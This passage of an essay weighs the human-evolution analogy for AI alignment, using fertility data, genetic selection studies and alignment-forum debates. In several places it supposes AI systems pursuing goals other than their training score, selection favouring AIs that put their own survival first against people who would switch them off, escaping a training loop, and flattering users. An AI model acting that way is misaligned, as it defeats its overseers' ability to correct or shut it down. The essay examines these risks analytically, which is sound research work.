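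In *The inclusive fitness controversy*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch agrees with the critics that crediting offspring to helpers, as Hamilton did, works only under two conditions. First, we must be able to divide each animal's reproductive success into separate parts, one for each helper, and add them up. Suppose that two workers in an insect colony could rear two of the queen's larvae each on their own but ten together. Six of the ten depend on both workers, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit. Second, the value of the help must depend only on the helper's genes. This condition fails if some larvae have genes that let them make better use of the same food.

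These problems shrink when genes have small effects. If two helpers each raise a colony's output by 1%, their combined effect might be to multiply it by 1.01 × 1.01 = 1.0201, while adding the two effects gives 1.02. If each helper doubled the output, multiplying would give 4 and adding would give 3. Evolution often proceeds by small changes, so adding effects may be a good approximation for much of it.

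Grafen's side has moved towards this position. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) accept that other quantities, such as the number of offspring, predict changes in gene frequency in a wider range of models. They follow Birch in keeping inclusive fitness as a framework for thinking about design, and argue that studying social behaviour would be nearly impossible without it. In *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, Levin and Grafen (2021) re-examined models in which other researchers had looked for maximisation and not found it. Those researchers had not used Hamilton's definition of inclusive fitness. When Levin and Grafen applied a reinterpreted version of it, and added an assumption about how traits mix, they found that organisms in the models did maximise inclusive fitness. The dispute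 continues, with Wild and West defending the theory against recent papers by Fromhage and colleagues, who say that it fails to predict how organisms behave and can't explain the sterile workers of termites.

This dispute matters less to the argument about AI than one might expect. Both camps agree that selection works by changing gene frequencies, and neither thinks that animals have inclusive fitness as a motive. If the critics are right, the first premise needs rewording, but it's still true that selection favoured genes that spread and that people mostly don't care whether their own genes do. The defenders' "as if" claim doesn't predict whether a man will donate when a sperm bank opens in his town.

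In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha asks when it makes sense to speak of goals in biology at all. He distinguishes treating an organism as an agent that pursues fitness from treating natural selection itself as an agent, a "Mother Nature" who picks designs. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it helps to treat an organism as an agent only if it has what Okasha calls "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits serve a common end. Similarly, a person's beliefs and wishes can explain what she does only if they are reasonably coherent. Organisms usually meet this condition, while genes and groups usually don't. Okasha is much more suspicious of treating natural selection as an agent, which alignment writers do whenever they say that evolution "wanted" people to have more children.

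### Selected for one thing, pursuing another

By the end of the dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre had given up that way of speaking. TekhneMakre compares evolution to a program that searches for computer-chip layouts with short delays. The program may find superb layouts, but it has no preferences among long-run futures and makes no plans to bring one about. People do have such goals, for example a flourishing civilisation that goes on making art and understanding the world, but evolution has none for them to betray.

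TekhneMakre therefore separates selection-misalignment, which requires only a selection process, from "values-misalignment", in which one agent makes another that then undermines its maker's goals. Humans can be misaligned with evolution only in the first sense. An AI trained to imitate people might likewise imitate them extremely well while pursuing something else.

This answers the objection that evolution has no goals, which Pope, who criticizes the analogy, agrees isn't the main problem with it. But it also limits what we can learn from the human case. AI developers have goals, and they turn them into a score that training raises. The score can leave out something they care about, and training can also produce a system that pursues something other than the score. Evolution can be evidence only about the second problem, because nobody wrote down inclusive fitness to try to express what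 they wanted.

The four standards also have different counterparts in AI:

| Standard | How people do by it today | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gene pool | No answer for humanity as a whole; most individuals pass up large gains | How a network scores in training compared with slightly different versions of itself |
| Number of copies | Very well | How many copies of a model are running |
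| Traits favoured at each time | Fairly well, since most people still want children | The particular behaviours that training reinforced |
| Existence | Well so far | How long a system stays in use without anyone replacing it |

A model can do very well by the second and fourth standards without doing what its makers intended. If millions of people use a chatbot because it flatters them, the number of copies running is a poor guide to its honesty. Continued existence is a more dangerous standard, since it could put AI systems in competition with the people who want to switch them off. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on natural selection and advanced AI, opens with a warning from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that selection will favour systems that put their own survival first unless people program them correctly. The paper contrasts this kind of selection with domestication,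 in which people decide which animals breed.

When Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with evolution, they have the training score in mind. Pope prefers to look at the behaviours that training reinforces. Describing how the simulated mouse was trained requires both. It was rewarded for getting the cheese, and training reinforced running to the upper right corner. Nobody could have told from the reward alone that the mouse would learn to run to the corner, or from its behaviour in training that this was a mistake.

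## What birth rates and genetic studies show

Researchers could tell that the simulated mouse had failed because it ended up in a corner with no cheese. The closest equivalent for people is to count their children and later descendants. Demographers and geneticists have done this extensively, but around 1990 two anthropologists disagreed sharply about whether we can learn anything from these counts about what evolution produced.

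### Turke and Symons

Paul Turke defended the studies that count offspring. According to Symons, Turke thought consciousness evolved to let people imagine how their choices would turn out in the new social conditions that culture kept creating. If that's right, people should cope fairly well with unfamiliar surroundings, and family size should be a measure of how well they cope.

Symons replied that family size is a poor guide to how a mind or body works. Fever probably helps mammals fight infection, but the animals with the highest fevers may have the fewest young because they were the sickest. He also discussed a study of the Yanomamö of the Amazon, in which men who had killed had more children than other men of the same age. Either a drive to kill or a drive to copy whatever wins respect could explain this, and counting children can't show which explanation is right.

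Symons also wrote that people in industrial societies "typically reproduce far below their potential", and that they know it. Everyone has heard of a couple with ordinary means and a very large family, yet few people copy them. He accused Turke's side of looking for hidden benefits whenever behaviour seemed bad for fitness. Among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, some smokers walked nine hours and worked another two for a twelve-hour supply of tobacco and cannabis. Heavy smokers owned less, and poorer men were less likely to marry. Symons saw no need for a hidden benefit, since these drugs were new to the Efe and there was no reason to expect smoking them to be adaptive.

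He was probably right that counting children can't identify a drive. But Cannell and his opponents disagree about results as well as motives, and counting children is the obvious way to test claims about results. Some claims about hidden benefits can also be tested, including the idea that having a small family leads to more descendants in later generations.

### How far birth rates have fallen

Demographers usually report the total fertility rate. Our World in Data defines it as the number of children a woman would have if she went through her childbearing years at a given year's birth rates for each age. For a population to hold steady, the average woman needs one daughter who survives to childbearing age. Women bear about 105 boys for every 100 girls, so one daughter takes about 2.05 births. If 98% of girls survive to childbearing age, the average woman needs 2.05/0.98, or about 2.1, births.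 This is the replacement rate in a rich country, and it is higher where more girls die young.

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world fertility rate at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. The rate was about 5 in the 1960s, according to Università Cattolica (2025). By 2024, 131 of 237 countries and areas were below 2.1, and these held 68% of the world's population, according to N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*.

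Fertility in the world as a whole may now have fallen below replacement too. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick write, in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), that humanity is "likely below replacement fertility" for the first time. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they adjusted the UN's projected rate of 2.23 for 2026 to reflect recent birth records and got at most 2.19, while they estimate the world replacement rate at 2.20. They concede that a gap this small could be measurement error. But *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, which supports adjusting the projection downward.

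Some national rates are far lower. The first column of figures below comes from Qazinform and Aris. The second is each rate divided by 2.1, which is roughly the size of the next generation relative to the current one if the rate lasts and nobody migrates.

| Country | Children per woman | Next generation as a share of this one |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea (latest) | about 0.8 | 38% |
| Singapore (2025) | 0.87 | 41% |
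| Thailand (2025) | 0.87 | 41% |
| Colombia (2025) | 1.01 | 48% |
| Iran (2025) | 1.35 | 64% |
| Tunisia (2024) | 1.45 | 69% |
| Mexico (2025) | 1.51 | 72% |

Annual birth rates can exaggerate a fall in family size. If every woman put off her next birth by a year, the rate would drop to zero for that year even if nobody ended up with a smaller family. Women can't postpone births forever, though, and many countries have had birth rates below replacement for decades.

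The decline started long before modern contraception. French families began to shrink in the late eighteenth century. White women in the United States had about seven children on average in 1800 and about three and a half in 1900. In England and Wales the rate fell from nearly five children per woman in the 1870s to below two in the early 1930s, almost thirty years before the pill. Couples limited births mostly through late marriage, abstinence, withdrawal, condoms and abortion. Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden burst of technology breaking the link between motives and reproduction therefore needs correcting, because people wanted smaller families before they had good ways to limit births.

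Better birth control may still have made later declines faster. Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future* reports that a woman in Mexico could expect about seven children in 1970. The decline that followed took about fifty years, compared with more than a century in some European countries. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the part of fertility that moves in step across 236 countries peaked in 1978, and Marginal Revolution suggests birth control, with some delay, as a reason. The economists think that none of the usual explanations fits the whole pattern, since the recent falls have been largest in poor and middle-income countries and among less educated women. They conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Because children come in whole numbers, a small change in preferences can then have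 a large effect. For example, if half of all women have one child fewer, a rate of 1.8 becomes 1.3.

None of this refutes Cannell by his own standard, which counts only extinction or near-extinction as failure. If the world settled at 1.5 children per woman, each generation would be about 71% the size of the one before. The population would then take about 28 generations, or more than 800 years, to fall from 9 billion to the 800,000 that his score implies for a typical great ape. But his case rests on a number that reflects past births and falling death rates, and it would look the same long after people had stopped replacing themselves.

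### Whether small families pay off later

Two healthy, well-educated children might leave more descendants than six poor ones, in which case stopping at two would help spread the parents' genes. But to produce as many grandchildren, the two would need to have three times as many children each, on average, as the six. If six children have two each, their parent has 12 grandchildren, and a parent of two can match this only if those children average six each.

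Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and colleagues (1995) looked for such an effect among 7,107 men they interviewed in Albuquerque, New Mexico, in the early 1990s. Children from large families got less education and earned less, but the men with the most children still had the most grandchildren.

Kaplan and colleagues suggested that parents evolved to keep investing in a child as long as more investment clearly improves its prospects. For foragers, the gains run out fairly soon, because extra food and teaching can improve a child's hunting only so much. In a modern economy, another year of school or a better university keeps raising a child's income, so parents keep spending and have few children. If this is right, parental investment is much like the taste for sugar, because the conditions that once kept it at a sensible level are gone.

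Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson (2012) used national registers to trace the children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. They measured social success by things such as school marks, education and income, and reproductive success by the number of descendants. People with few children had more socially successful descendants, especially if the family was well off to start with, but they also had fewer descendants, and the gap didn't close in later generations. The number of children a person had was a good predictor of how many descendants they had several generations later.

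This is the best evidence against the idea that small families are good for fitness after all, but it doesn't cover disasters. The anthropologists James Boone and Karen Kessler argued in 1999 that wealth might increase fitness only in a famine or an epidemic, when poor families die out and rich ones survive. Twentieth-century Sweden had no disaster on that scale, so the Uppsala records can't rule this out. But a rich family would have to survive a disaster far better than its neighbours to make up for several generations of having fewer children, and modern welfare states have narrowed such differences in survival.

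For Yudkowsky and Soares, these two studies rule out the claim that people who limit their families are maximising their fitness in the long run. Sotala can accept this, since he never claimed that people maximise fitness. He can also point out that the parents in both studies seem to have cared a great deal about their children, and that this care helped keep their families small.

### Money, status and children

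If people do not aim directly at having descendants, they may instead pursue things that used to result in more descendants. Alexander (1990) described how reputation may lead to power, power to wealth, and wealth to the resources needed for reproduction. A person could pursue any of these while sincerely denying any interest in reproductive success. In many traditional societies, richer and more powerful men had more children, often because they had more wives.

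Daniel Vining argued in 1986 that the link between status and fitness had broken down in modern societies. Reviewing earlier research, mostly on Americans, he found that people with more money, success or measured ability tended to have fewer children. The exceptions were people who had their families between about 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising. Vining thought that defenders of the link had relied too heavily on that unusual generation.

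Daniel Pérusse (1993) asked more than 400 men in Quebec about their sex lives and their children. Status had no clear relation to the number of children. He then estimated how many conceptions each man would have caused without contraception, using the number of his partners and how often he had sex with each. For example, if each act has a 3% chance of leading to conception, fifty acts with one partner give a 78% chance of at least one conception (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). Ten acts with each of five partners give an expected 1.3 women who conceive (5 × (1 − 0.97¹⁰)). High-status men scored much higher on this sort of measure, and in some groups status accounted for as much as 62% of the differences between men.

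Pérusse's result fits the position of Yudkowsky and Soares very closely. Status still brought men more sex, as it presumably did for their ancestors, but because of contraception and monogamy, more sex no longer led to more children. The study's main weakness is that the men reported their own sexual histories, and high-status men may be more inclined to boast.

Swedish registers avoid that problem and show a different pattern. Martin Kolk (2022) added up the incomes that Swedes born between 1940 and 1970 received over their working lives. In every birth year he studied, men with higher incomes had more children. Women with higher incomes had fewer children if they were born early in this period and more if they were born later. Childless men and women had especially low incomes.

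The disagreement with Vining comes partly from how income is measured. Women at home with small children look poor if income is measured at thirty, but measuring it over a working life includes the years in which they can catch up. The Swedish setting may also matter, because parental leave and cheap childcare make it easier to combine a career with a family. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because men may earn more once they have children to support. But winning the lottery made the men discussed earlier more likely to marry and have children, which suggests that at least some of the effect runs from money to children.

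Kolk's finding partly supports Cannell and Sotala. In Sweden, a rich country where every kind of contraception is available, men with more resources still tend to have more children. But most of this link comes from high incomes among parents of two, three or four children, and hardly any rich Swedes raise ten, though they could afford to.

### How many children people want

Sotala gives more weight to what people want than to birth rates, and surveys mostly support this. In Gallup's 2023 poll, Americans said on average that the ideal family had about 2.7 children, while the country's fertility rate was about 1.6. The comparison is somewhat imperfect because the poll asked about families in general, and a person may think three children ideal for somebody else.

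Éva Beaujouan and Caroline Berghammer (2019) made a better comparison, using women born in the early 1970s in 19 European countries and the United States. They compared how many children young women intended to have with how many women born in the same years had by about forty. In every country the women ended up with fewer children than they had intended, and more were childless than had planned to be. Many had started late, failed to find a partner in time, or decided that they couldn't afford another child.

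So low fertility partly reflects people's failure to have as many children as they want, and doesn't show that they have stopped wanting children. This supports Sotala's argument, but less than it might, because the number of children people want has fallen too. In surveys, women in Niger have said they would like about nine children. The desire to have children may be nearly universal, but the number people want depends heavily on where they live, and most people in rich countries would be content with just enough children to replace themselves.

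A growing minority of adults do not want children. Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal (2022) surveyed 1,500 adults in Michigan and found that about 22% had no children and did not want any. Their later study of national data found that the share of younger American adults without children who did not want them rose from 14% in 2002 to 29% in 2022. Some of these people will change their minds, and some people who want children won't have them. Even so, the desire for children is less robust than hunger, because about a fifth of a population can lack it, while almost everyone feels hunger.

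These surveys don't measure inclusive fitness, because they leave out any help that childless people give to relatives. But that help would have to produce two extra nieces or nephews to make up for each child they don't have. There is little sign of this in countries where most brothers and sisters have one or two children.

### Do people live in the wrong environment?

The argument that human drives track fitness only under ancestral conditions assumes that modern conditions are very different. Biologists call the resulting mismatch adaptive lag. Laland and Brown (2006), in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*, accept that every species has some adaptive lag, because selection takes time, but deny that humans have an unusually large amount.

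Animals change their surroundings to suit themselves. Earthworms descend from animals that lived in water and still have bodies suited to it. They can live on land because their tunnels and casts change the soil so that they can draw in more water. People change their surroundings on a much larger scale. Clothes, fires and air conditioning keep temperatures near the range that human bodies tolerate, and cups are made to fit human hands and mouths. A modern city may look nothing like the savanna but still make many of the same demands on its residents.

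Such changes also cause new problems. Crowded towns exposed people to measles, smallpox and typhoid. Laland and Brown argue that people usually fix such problems with further inventions, such as sewers and vaccines, much faster than genes could change. Where inventions fail, the problem leads to natural selection instead. When farmers in part of West Africa cleared forest to grow yams, mosquitoes bred in the standing water that collected in the clearings, and malaria spread. The sickle-cell gene, which protects people who carry one copy from malaria, then became more common. Neighbouring peoples who speak related languages but farm differently don't show the same increase.

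Selection can be quick enough for this. Laland and Brown cite a review of 62 species in which the typical strength of selection would move a trait by one standard deviation in 25 generations, or about 500 years for humans. (This works out if about a quarter of the variation is heritable, since the review's median figure of 0.16 times 0.25 gives 0.04 standard deviations per generation.) The philosopher David Buller says in Scientific American's *Evolution of the Mind* that selection can radically change a population's life history, such as the timing of growth and reproduction, in as few as 18 generations, or about 450 years.

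Buller also questions whether a single ancestral environment shaped the human mind. Evolutionary psychologists usually look to the Pleistocene, which ended about 10,000 years ago. But the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp has traced care, panic and play to early primates, and fear, rage, seeking and lust to animals that lived before mammals. Little is known about the social lives of early humans, and modern foragers differ too much from each other to show what those lives were like. Buller adds that even unchanged genes will produce a different mind in a child who grows up in different surroundings, which is close to Pope's point about lifetime learning.

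This evidence counts against the view that people are adapted to the Stone Age and out of place in the modern world. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument doesn't depend on when human drives evolved. Lust is hundreds of millions of years old and has persisted through many changes of environment, but none of the earlier changes gave animals a pill that separated sex from conception. A drive may have worked in many past environments and still be poorly suited to a new one.

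The claim that people build a world to suit themselves has a similar difficulty, because they build it to suit what they want, which may not serve their genes. Houses keep children warm and alive, so in that case what people want mostly matches what serves their genes. But people also built ice-cream factories, which satisfy their tastes and can harm their health. Laland and Brown treat the taste for sugar, salt and fat as an exception, and suggest that diet pills or genetic engineering may one day fix the harm. This might protect people's health, but nobody has a comparable reason to change people's contentment with having one child.

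Laland and Brown's strongest evidence is population growth. They point out that human numbers grew rapidly after people took up farming and later medicine, exactly when the mismatch should have begun to reduce fitness. Even Symons repeated John Tooby's remark that people since the invention of farming can't have been behaving too badly for their genes, as there are so many more of them. Laland and Brown argued that world population should shrink if modern behaviour were largely harmful to fitness, and they wrote in 2006 that no such decline was expected.

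Forecasters now expect the world's population to peak. The UN's central projection puts the peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect about 9 billion around 2056. Laland and Brown also described countries that had completed the shift to small families as having roughly stable populations, with marginal growth or decline. But two successive generations at South Korea's present birth rate would leave about 15% of the original number, which is far more than a marginal decline. A forecast is not yet a result, as Cannell insisted in his argument about the future. But the birth rates behind these forecasts are already on record, and they weaken the case that modern behaviour still suits people's genes.

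### Whether selection will bring larger families back

People who have no children because they don't want them can't pass that preference on to offspring. Cannell expects this to act as a safety mechanism.

Suppose that out of every 100 women, 20 have no children, 25 have one, 40 have two and 15 have three. Together they have 150 children, an average of 1.5 each. But 45 of those children come from families of three, 80 from families of two, and only 25 are only children. The average child therefore comes from a family of

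(45 × 3 + 80 × 2 + 25 × 1) / 150 = 2.13

children, which is 0.63 more than the average woman has. If a fifth of the differences in family size pass from parents to children, the next generation will want and have about 0.63 × 0.2 = 0.13 more children each. At that pace, and with nothing else changing, it takes about five generations, or 150 years, to get from 1.5 back to 2.1.

Jason Collins and Lionel Page (2019) built this effect into population forecasts. The UN's model assumes that fertility in countries with small families will settle around a long-run level. When Collins and Page let fertility be partly heritable, it rose again in their projections as people from larger families became a larger share of the population. They concluded that world population was unlikely to stabilise in the foreseeable future. National fertility rates have fallen since then, but the effect is slow enough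 that a few years of decline can't refute it.

Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist (2014) reached a more guarded conclusion. In their model, people pick up ways of life from their parents and others around them, and some ways of life go with smaller families. If no new ways of life appear, fertility rises because children tend to resemble their parents. But if new low-fertility ways of life keep appearing quickly, fertility can stay low indefinitely, because whatever made people resist earlier reasons for having few children may not help them resist new ones.

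The Amish, a Christian farming people in North America, show how strong the effect can be when a way of life resists change. They have around six children per family, and most of those children stay in the community as adults. Their population has grown from a few thousand in 1900 to about 400,000, doubling roughly every twenty years. This growth is due far more to upbringing than to genes, and it will last only as long as the children continue to stay.

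Geneticists have looked for selection in living people using polygenic scores, which add up the small statistical effects of many gene variants to predict a trait. Jonathan Beauchamp (2016) compared these scores with how many children Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953 had over their lives. People with higher scores for education tended to have fewer children. He estimated that selection was lowering education by about a month and a half per generation, a tiny effect compared with the years that better schooling had added.

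Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern among 109,120 Icelanders. Those with higher genetic scores for education had children later and had fewer of them, even among people with equal schooling. The average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade among people born between 1910 and 1990. At this rate, a fall of one standard deviation would take a thousand years. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, so Kong and colleagues thought the true decline could be two or three times as fast.

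David Hugh-Jones and Abdel Abdellaoui (2022) examined 33 polygenic scores in about 410,000 British people. People whose scores predicted higher earnings, more education or better health tended to have fewer children. This pattern was strongest among poorer people and those who became parents young, and it reversed among older parents. Kolk and Kieron Barclay (2019) found a different pattern among Swedish men who took tests for military service. When they compared brothers, men in the lowest-scoring group had 0.56 fewer children than men with average scores. Selection still occurs in modern countries, but its direction seems to depend on when and where people live.

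Iain Mathieson and colleagues (2023) used data on more than 785,000 people to find 43 places in the genome that affect how many children people have or whether they have any, so selection has genetic variation to act on. However, Felix Tropf and colleagues (2017) found that the genetic influences on family size vary a good deal between countries and generations, which makes a return to large families harder to predict. They compared how much common variants explain within single populations with how much they explain when several populations are pooled. Pooling made no difference for height, but up to three-quarters of the genetic influence on number of children disappeared. A variant that raised fertility in Sweden in 1950 may therefore have no effect there in 2050.

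There is also little sign so far that selection favours a stronger wish for children. The clearest effects in the American and Icelandic studies involve education and having children early. A first child at twenty adds the same amount to a parent's fitness whether the pregnancy was planned or accidental. If selection does raise birth rates again, it may do so by spreading new proxies, such as impatience or a dislike of school, that happen to go with larger families in the present environment.

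A rebound would support Cannell's claim about the species, because it would show that low fertility corrects itself before humans come near extinction. It would give less support to the claim that human drives have continued to work well, because the correction comes from replacing people who have few children with the descendants of people who have many, without changing what the first group wants.

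## Whether growing power widens the gap between drives and fitness

Natural selection takes generations to change what people want, and meanwhile people keep finding new ways to get it. Alignment writers use the term *optimisation power* for this ability to steer the world towards chosen outcomes through intelligence, technology or organisation. A forager who loves sweet things can take honey from a few bees' nests a year, while a modern person can buy a kilo of sugar with a few minutes' wages. Soares fears that the better a creature becomes at satisfying a drive, the less the result will resemble what the drive was selected for. Cannell thinks the human record shows otherwise. They disagree partly about how to measure the gap between drives and fitness.

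### One set of drives, three verdicts

Suppose, as a toy model with invented numbers, that a person has a budget B of money, time and effort, and that raising each child takes c of it. The person always spends 30% of the budget on children and the rest on comforts. They then have 0.3B/c children, when they could have had at most B/c.

| Budget B | Cost of a child c | Children | Most possible | Shortfall | Share achieved |
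|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 7 | 30% |
| 100 | 1 | 30 | 100 | 70 | 30% |
| 100 | 20 | 1.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 30% |

The drives are the same in every row, and so is the share achieved. The person in the second row has the most children but also the largest shortfall, while the person in the third has the fewest children and the smallest shortfall. A tenfold increase in power can therefore produce both far more children and a far larger shortfall, so Cannell and his critics can each cite a measure that supports their view.

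The case in the third row is a little like life in a rich country, where long schooling makes each child expensive. A richer person can have fewer children than a poorer one without wanting children any less.

The model's assumption of a fixed share is doubtful, since even rich Swedes seldom have very large families. Suppose instead that someone wants only two children. If each child costs 1, this person has 2 of a possible 10 children on the small budget and 2 of a possible 100 on the large one, so the share falls from 20% to 2%. Growing power widens the gap here because the person wants no more children.

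Power can also bring substitutes. If a person wanted only something small to look after, and a dog cost 1 unit while a child cost 20, they would spend the 30 units in the third row on thirty dogs and have no children. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes lists puppies alongside ice cream, video games, social media and fentanyl as things that trigger inborn drives more strongly or directly than earlier things did. He thinks technology still can't do this very well with the drives behind people's most cherished values, which centre on other people, but he worries about artificial friends with expressive faces and voices. Most parents don't see a dog as a substitute for a child, and the gap between drives and fitness will stay limited as long as they have no other substitute.

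### Divergence at extremes and the fixed angle

Cannell suggests in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* that one could measure how well two goals agree by their dot product. We can picture this as two arrows, one pointing where fitness would take the world and the other where human desires take it. If the angle between them is θ, a journey of length d along the second arrow makes

d · cos θ

of progress along the first, and drifts d · sin θ sideways. At an angle of about 73°, cos θ is 0.3. A journey of 10 then makes 3 units of progress and drifts 9.5, while a journey of 100 makes 30 and drifts 95. The first two rows of the table follow this pattern. Greater power lengthens the journey, so the drift grows, but so does the progress, and Cannell cares about the progress.

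This picture assumes that the angle stays below 90° however far the journey goes, and that the drift is harmless. In the toy model, comforts use up 70% of the budget but don't harm the children. But weapons and pollution are harmful by-products of what people want, and an AI that covered the land with solar panels for its own purposes would be using space that people needed.

A critic who argued with Cannell in the comments under Sotala's post rejected the first assumption. On this view, greater power opens up new options rather than magnifying a small error, and among those options the proxy and the target may be no more closely related than two random directions. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. With 10,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.01 in size and is as likely to be negative as positive,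 so moving 1,000 units along the proxy would typically lead about ten units towards the target or ten units away from it.

Soares's claim about extremes roughly requires that there be an option that satisfies the drive better than anything available now but does almost nothing for the target, and that the creature be able to find it and willing to take it. The critic granted that people have so far invented few such options, and attributed this to a lack of ability. Cannell replied that he had used the arrows only for convenience. He said that any practical agent will fail in some imaginable environment, and that its performance in the real one is what matters.

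The human record doesn't fit a fixed angle between drives and fitness very well. Vaccines served people's love of their children and also helped them pass on their genes, whereas the pill served their desire for sex and did much less for their genes. The angle depends on which drive people are serving and what they have just invented, so an average over the past 10,000 years is a poor guide to the next invention. But nothing in the record suggests that new options point in random directions. People choose inventions that suit their desires, and many of those desires still concern their families.

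In the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, a reader asked Cannell to choose between two worlds. In World A, human drives serve fitness only while the environment stays fairly close to the ancestral one and people don't have too much power. In World B, human drives still serve fitness even when people have enormous power. Cannell answered that people left the ancestral environment about 10,000 years ago and have flourished since. He said even World A would be a partial success if a few million people survived, in bodies or in detailed simulations. That would be less than 1% of today's population, but more than the number he implies for a typical great ape. Much of the disagreement about future power is about whether this result would be acceptable.

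### Futures with little or no DNA

Byrnes offers a story to replace the usual analogy. A minor goddess called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high inclusive fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and inborn drives such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar. After testing them in Africa and adjusting the design somewhat, she leaves them alone until 2025. Ev is more like an AI developer than evolution is, because she has foresight.

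When she returns, she finds people who care intensely about the position of Jupiter and play exploration games without leaving the house. They have also begun to alter her design, taking drugs to reduce their appetite or improve their attention. Byrnes doesn't think we can tell whether she would be pleased, because several goals would have led her to the same design. But she would be surprised, and he thinks AI developers should expect surprises too.

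Critics most often mention a future in which people copy their minds into computers. Cannell expects such people to run vast simulations of their ancestors, which would preserve and multiply the information in human DNA. His critic in that exchange objected that if "DNA" can mean almost anything, almost any future will count as a success for evolution. Some arithmetic supports the objection. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes at two bits per letter. A 20-terabyte disk could hold more than 26,000 genomes, so some 300,000 disks could hold as many as there are people alive. Nobody would call those disks a triumph for the human species. The genes in Cannell's simulations would at least be doing something, but if that matters, he needs to measure success by more than the number of copies.

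Another reader described three possible outcomes. In the first, a hostile AI destroys all life. In the second, everyone becomes some sort of machine and no DNA is left, which the reader considers an equally complete failure in evolutionary terms. In the third, some people stay biological out of nostalgia, though the reader doubts that anyone can predict whether this would happen. Somebody then asked whether photosynthesis had also been a catastrophe, since it filled the air with oxygen and poisoned much of what was then alive. The reader said yes, because most lineages of the time died out, even though life later became more diverse. That is the right answer if the question is whether *human* drives serve *human* genes, because a thriving successor doesn't help the genes it replaces.

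The effect of reproductive technology is less clear. One commenter argued that editing the genes of living people to give them whatever traits they want would be terrible for the genes they already have, but only wholesale rewriting would stop people from passing those genes on. Two unrelated people differ at several million places in their DNA, so parents who changed a hundred of these would still pass on almost everything they otherwise would have.

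Other inventions might make children easier to have and raise. Artificial wombs would remove the burden of pregnancy, and machines might take over much of the work of raising a child. If c in the toy model fell from 20 to 2, the person who spends a fixed share would go from 1.5 children to 15, while the person who wants two would still have two. Sperm banks already let men have offspring with very little effort or expense, but few men donate, which suggests that the person who wants two is more realistic.

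Space settlement is the best case for Cannell's position. A commenter on Soares's post argued that if humans settle the galaxy, intelligence will have made them far better at spreading their genes than any other animal. No other species on Earth would get there without them, and humans would have this advantage even if every settler went for adventure or money. Frontiers may also favour people who have large families. Claudia Moreau and colleagues (2011) traced the families who settled the Saguenay region of Quebec and found that women on the moving frontier had more children who later married than women in the settled areas behind it. But the argument assumes that the settlers have bodies. Sending a mind on a chip to another star would be much easier than sending a family with its air, water and food, so the power that makes settlement possible may also make it likely that the settlers carry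 no genes.

### Selection speed against technology speed

Cannell relies on selection to repair drives that stop working. One reader of his post objected, in terms of AI training, that continued training doesn't help if it has already produced something with different goals that changes much faster than the training loop does and is about to escape it.

At the typical strength of selection described earlier, a trait shifts by only about a tenth of a standard deviation in fifty years, whereas the contraceptive pill spread in five. If a new technology changes the effects of a drive every fifty years, selection will have barely started to respond to one change when the next arrives.

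This matters less if all the changes favour the same correction. A strong wish for babies would have helped people pass on their genes under nearly every method of birth control so far, so selection could keep strengthening it for centuries. If each new technology favours a different trait, the small changes made by selection partly cancel out. And once people can copy minds or rewrite genomes, they can undo in a year whatever selection has achieved, or escape selection altogether.

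Culture creates a similar difficulty. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) observes that when culture changed slowly, reproduction kept it in check fairly well. Monasteries, for example, could never take over a society, because monks had no children to replace them. Now that culture changes quickly compared with a human life, far more people live in cultures that are very bad at reproducing.

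Someone defending Cannell said that survival of the fittest would apply even to future AIs and alien civilisations. This concedes the argument, as someone replied. If selection among machines replaces selection among genes, it will no longer correct human drives in favour of human genes. So although selection could plausibly reverse low birth rates over several centuries, as the models of a fertility rebound suggest, it can't be relied on to protect human genes from a technology that makes them unnecessary within a few decades.

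### Where human power came from

All this assumes that power can grow very fast, as it did for humans. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that human power grew that fast for a reason that doesn't apply to AI.

Most animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and the next generation has to start again with slightly different genes. Humans, however, pass on part of what they learn through culture. Pope estimates that culture therefore advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts twenty years, or about 630 million seconds, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time that evolution makes one. If one part in 10,000 of this learning survives in the culture, more than 100,000 updates are passed on.

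The figure of one in 10,000 is a guess, and the calculation treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection, though Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better. So the result is at best a rough indication of scale. But it offers an explanation of why human abilities grew rapidly without any great change to the brain, which is that evolved brains had already been making billions of learning steps that were then lost.

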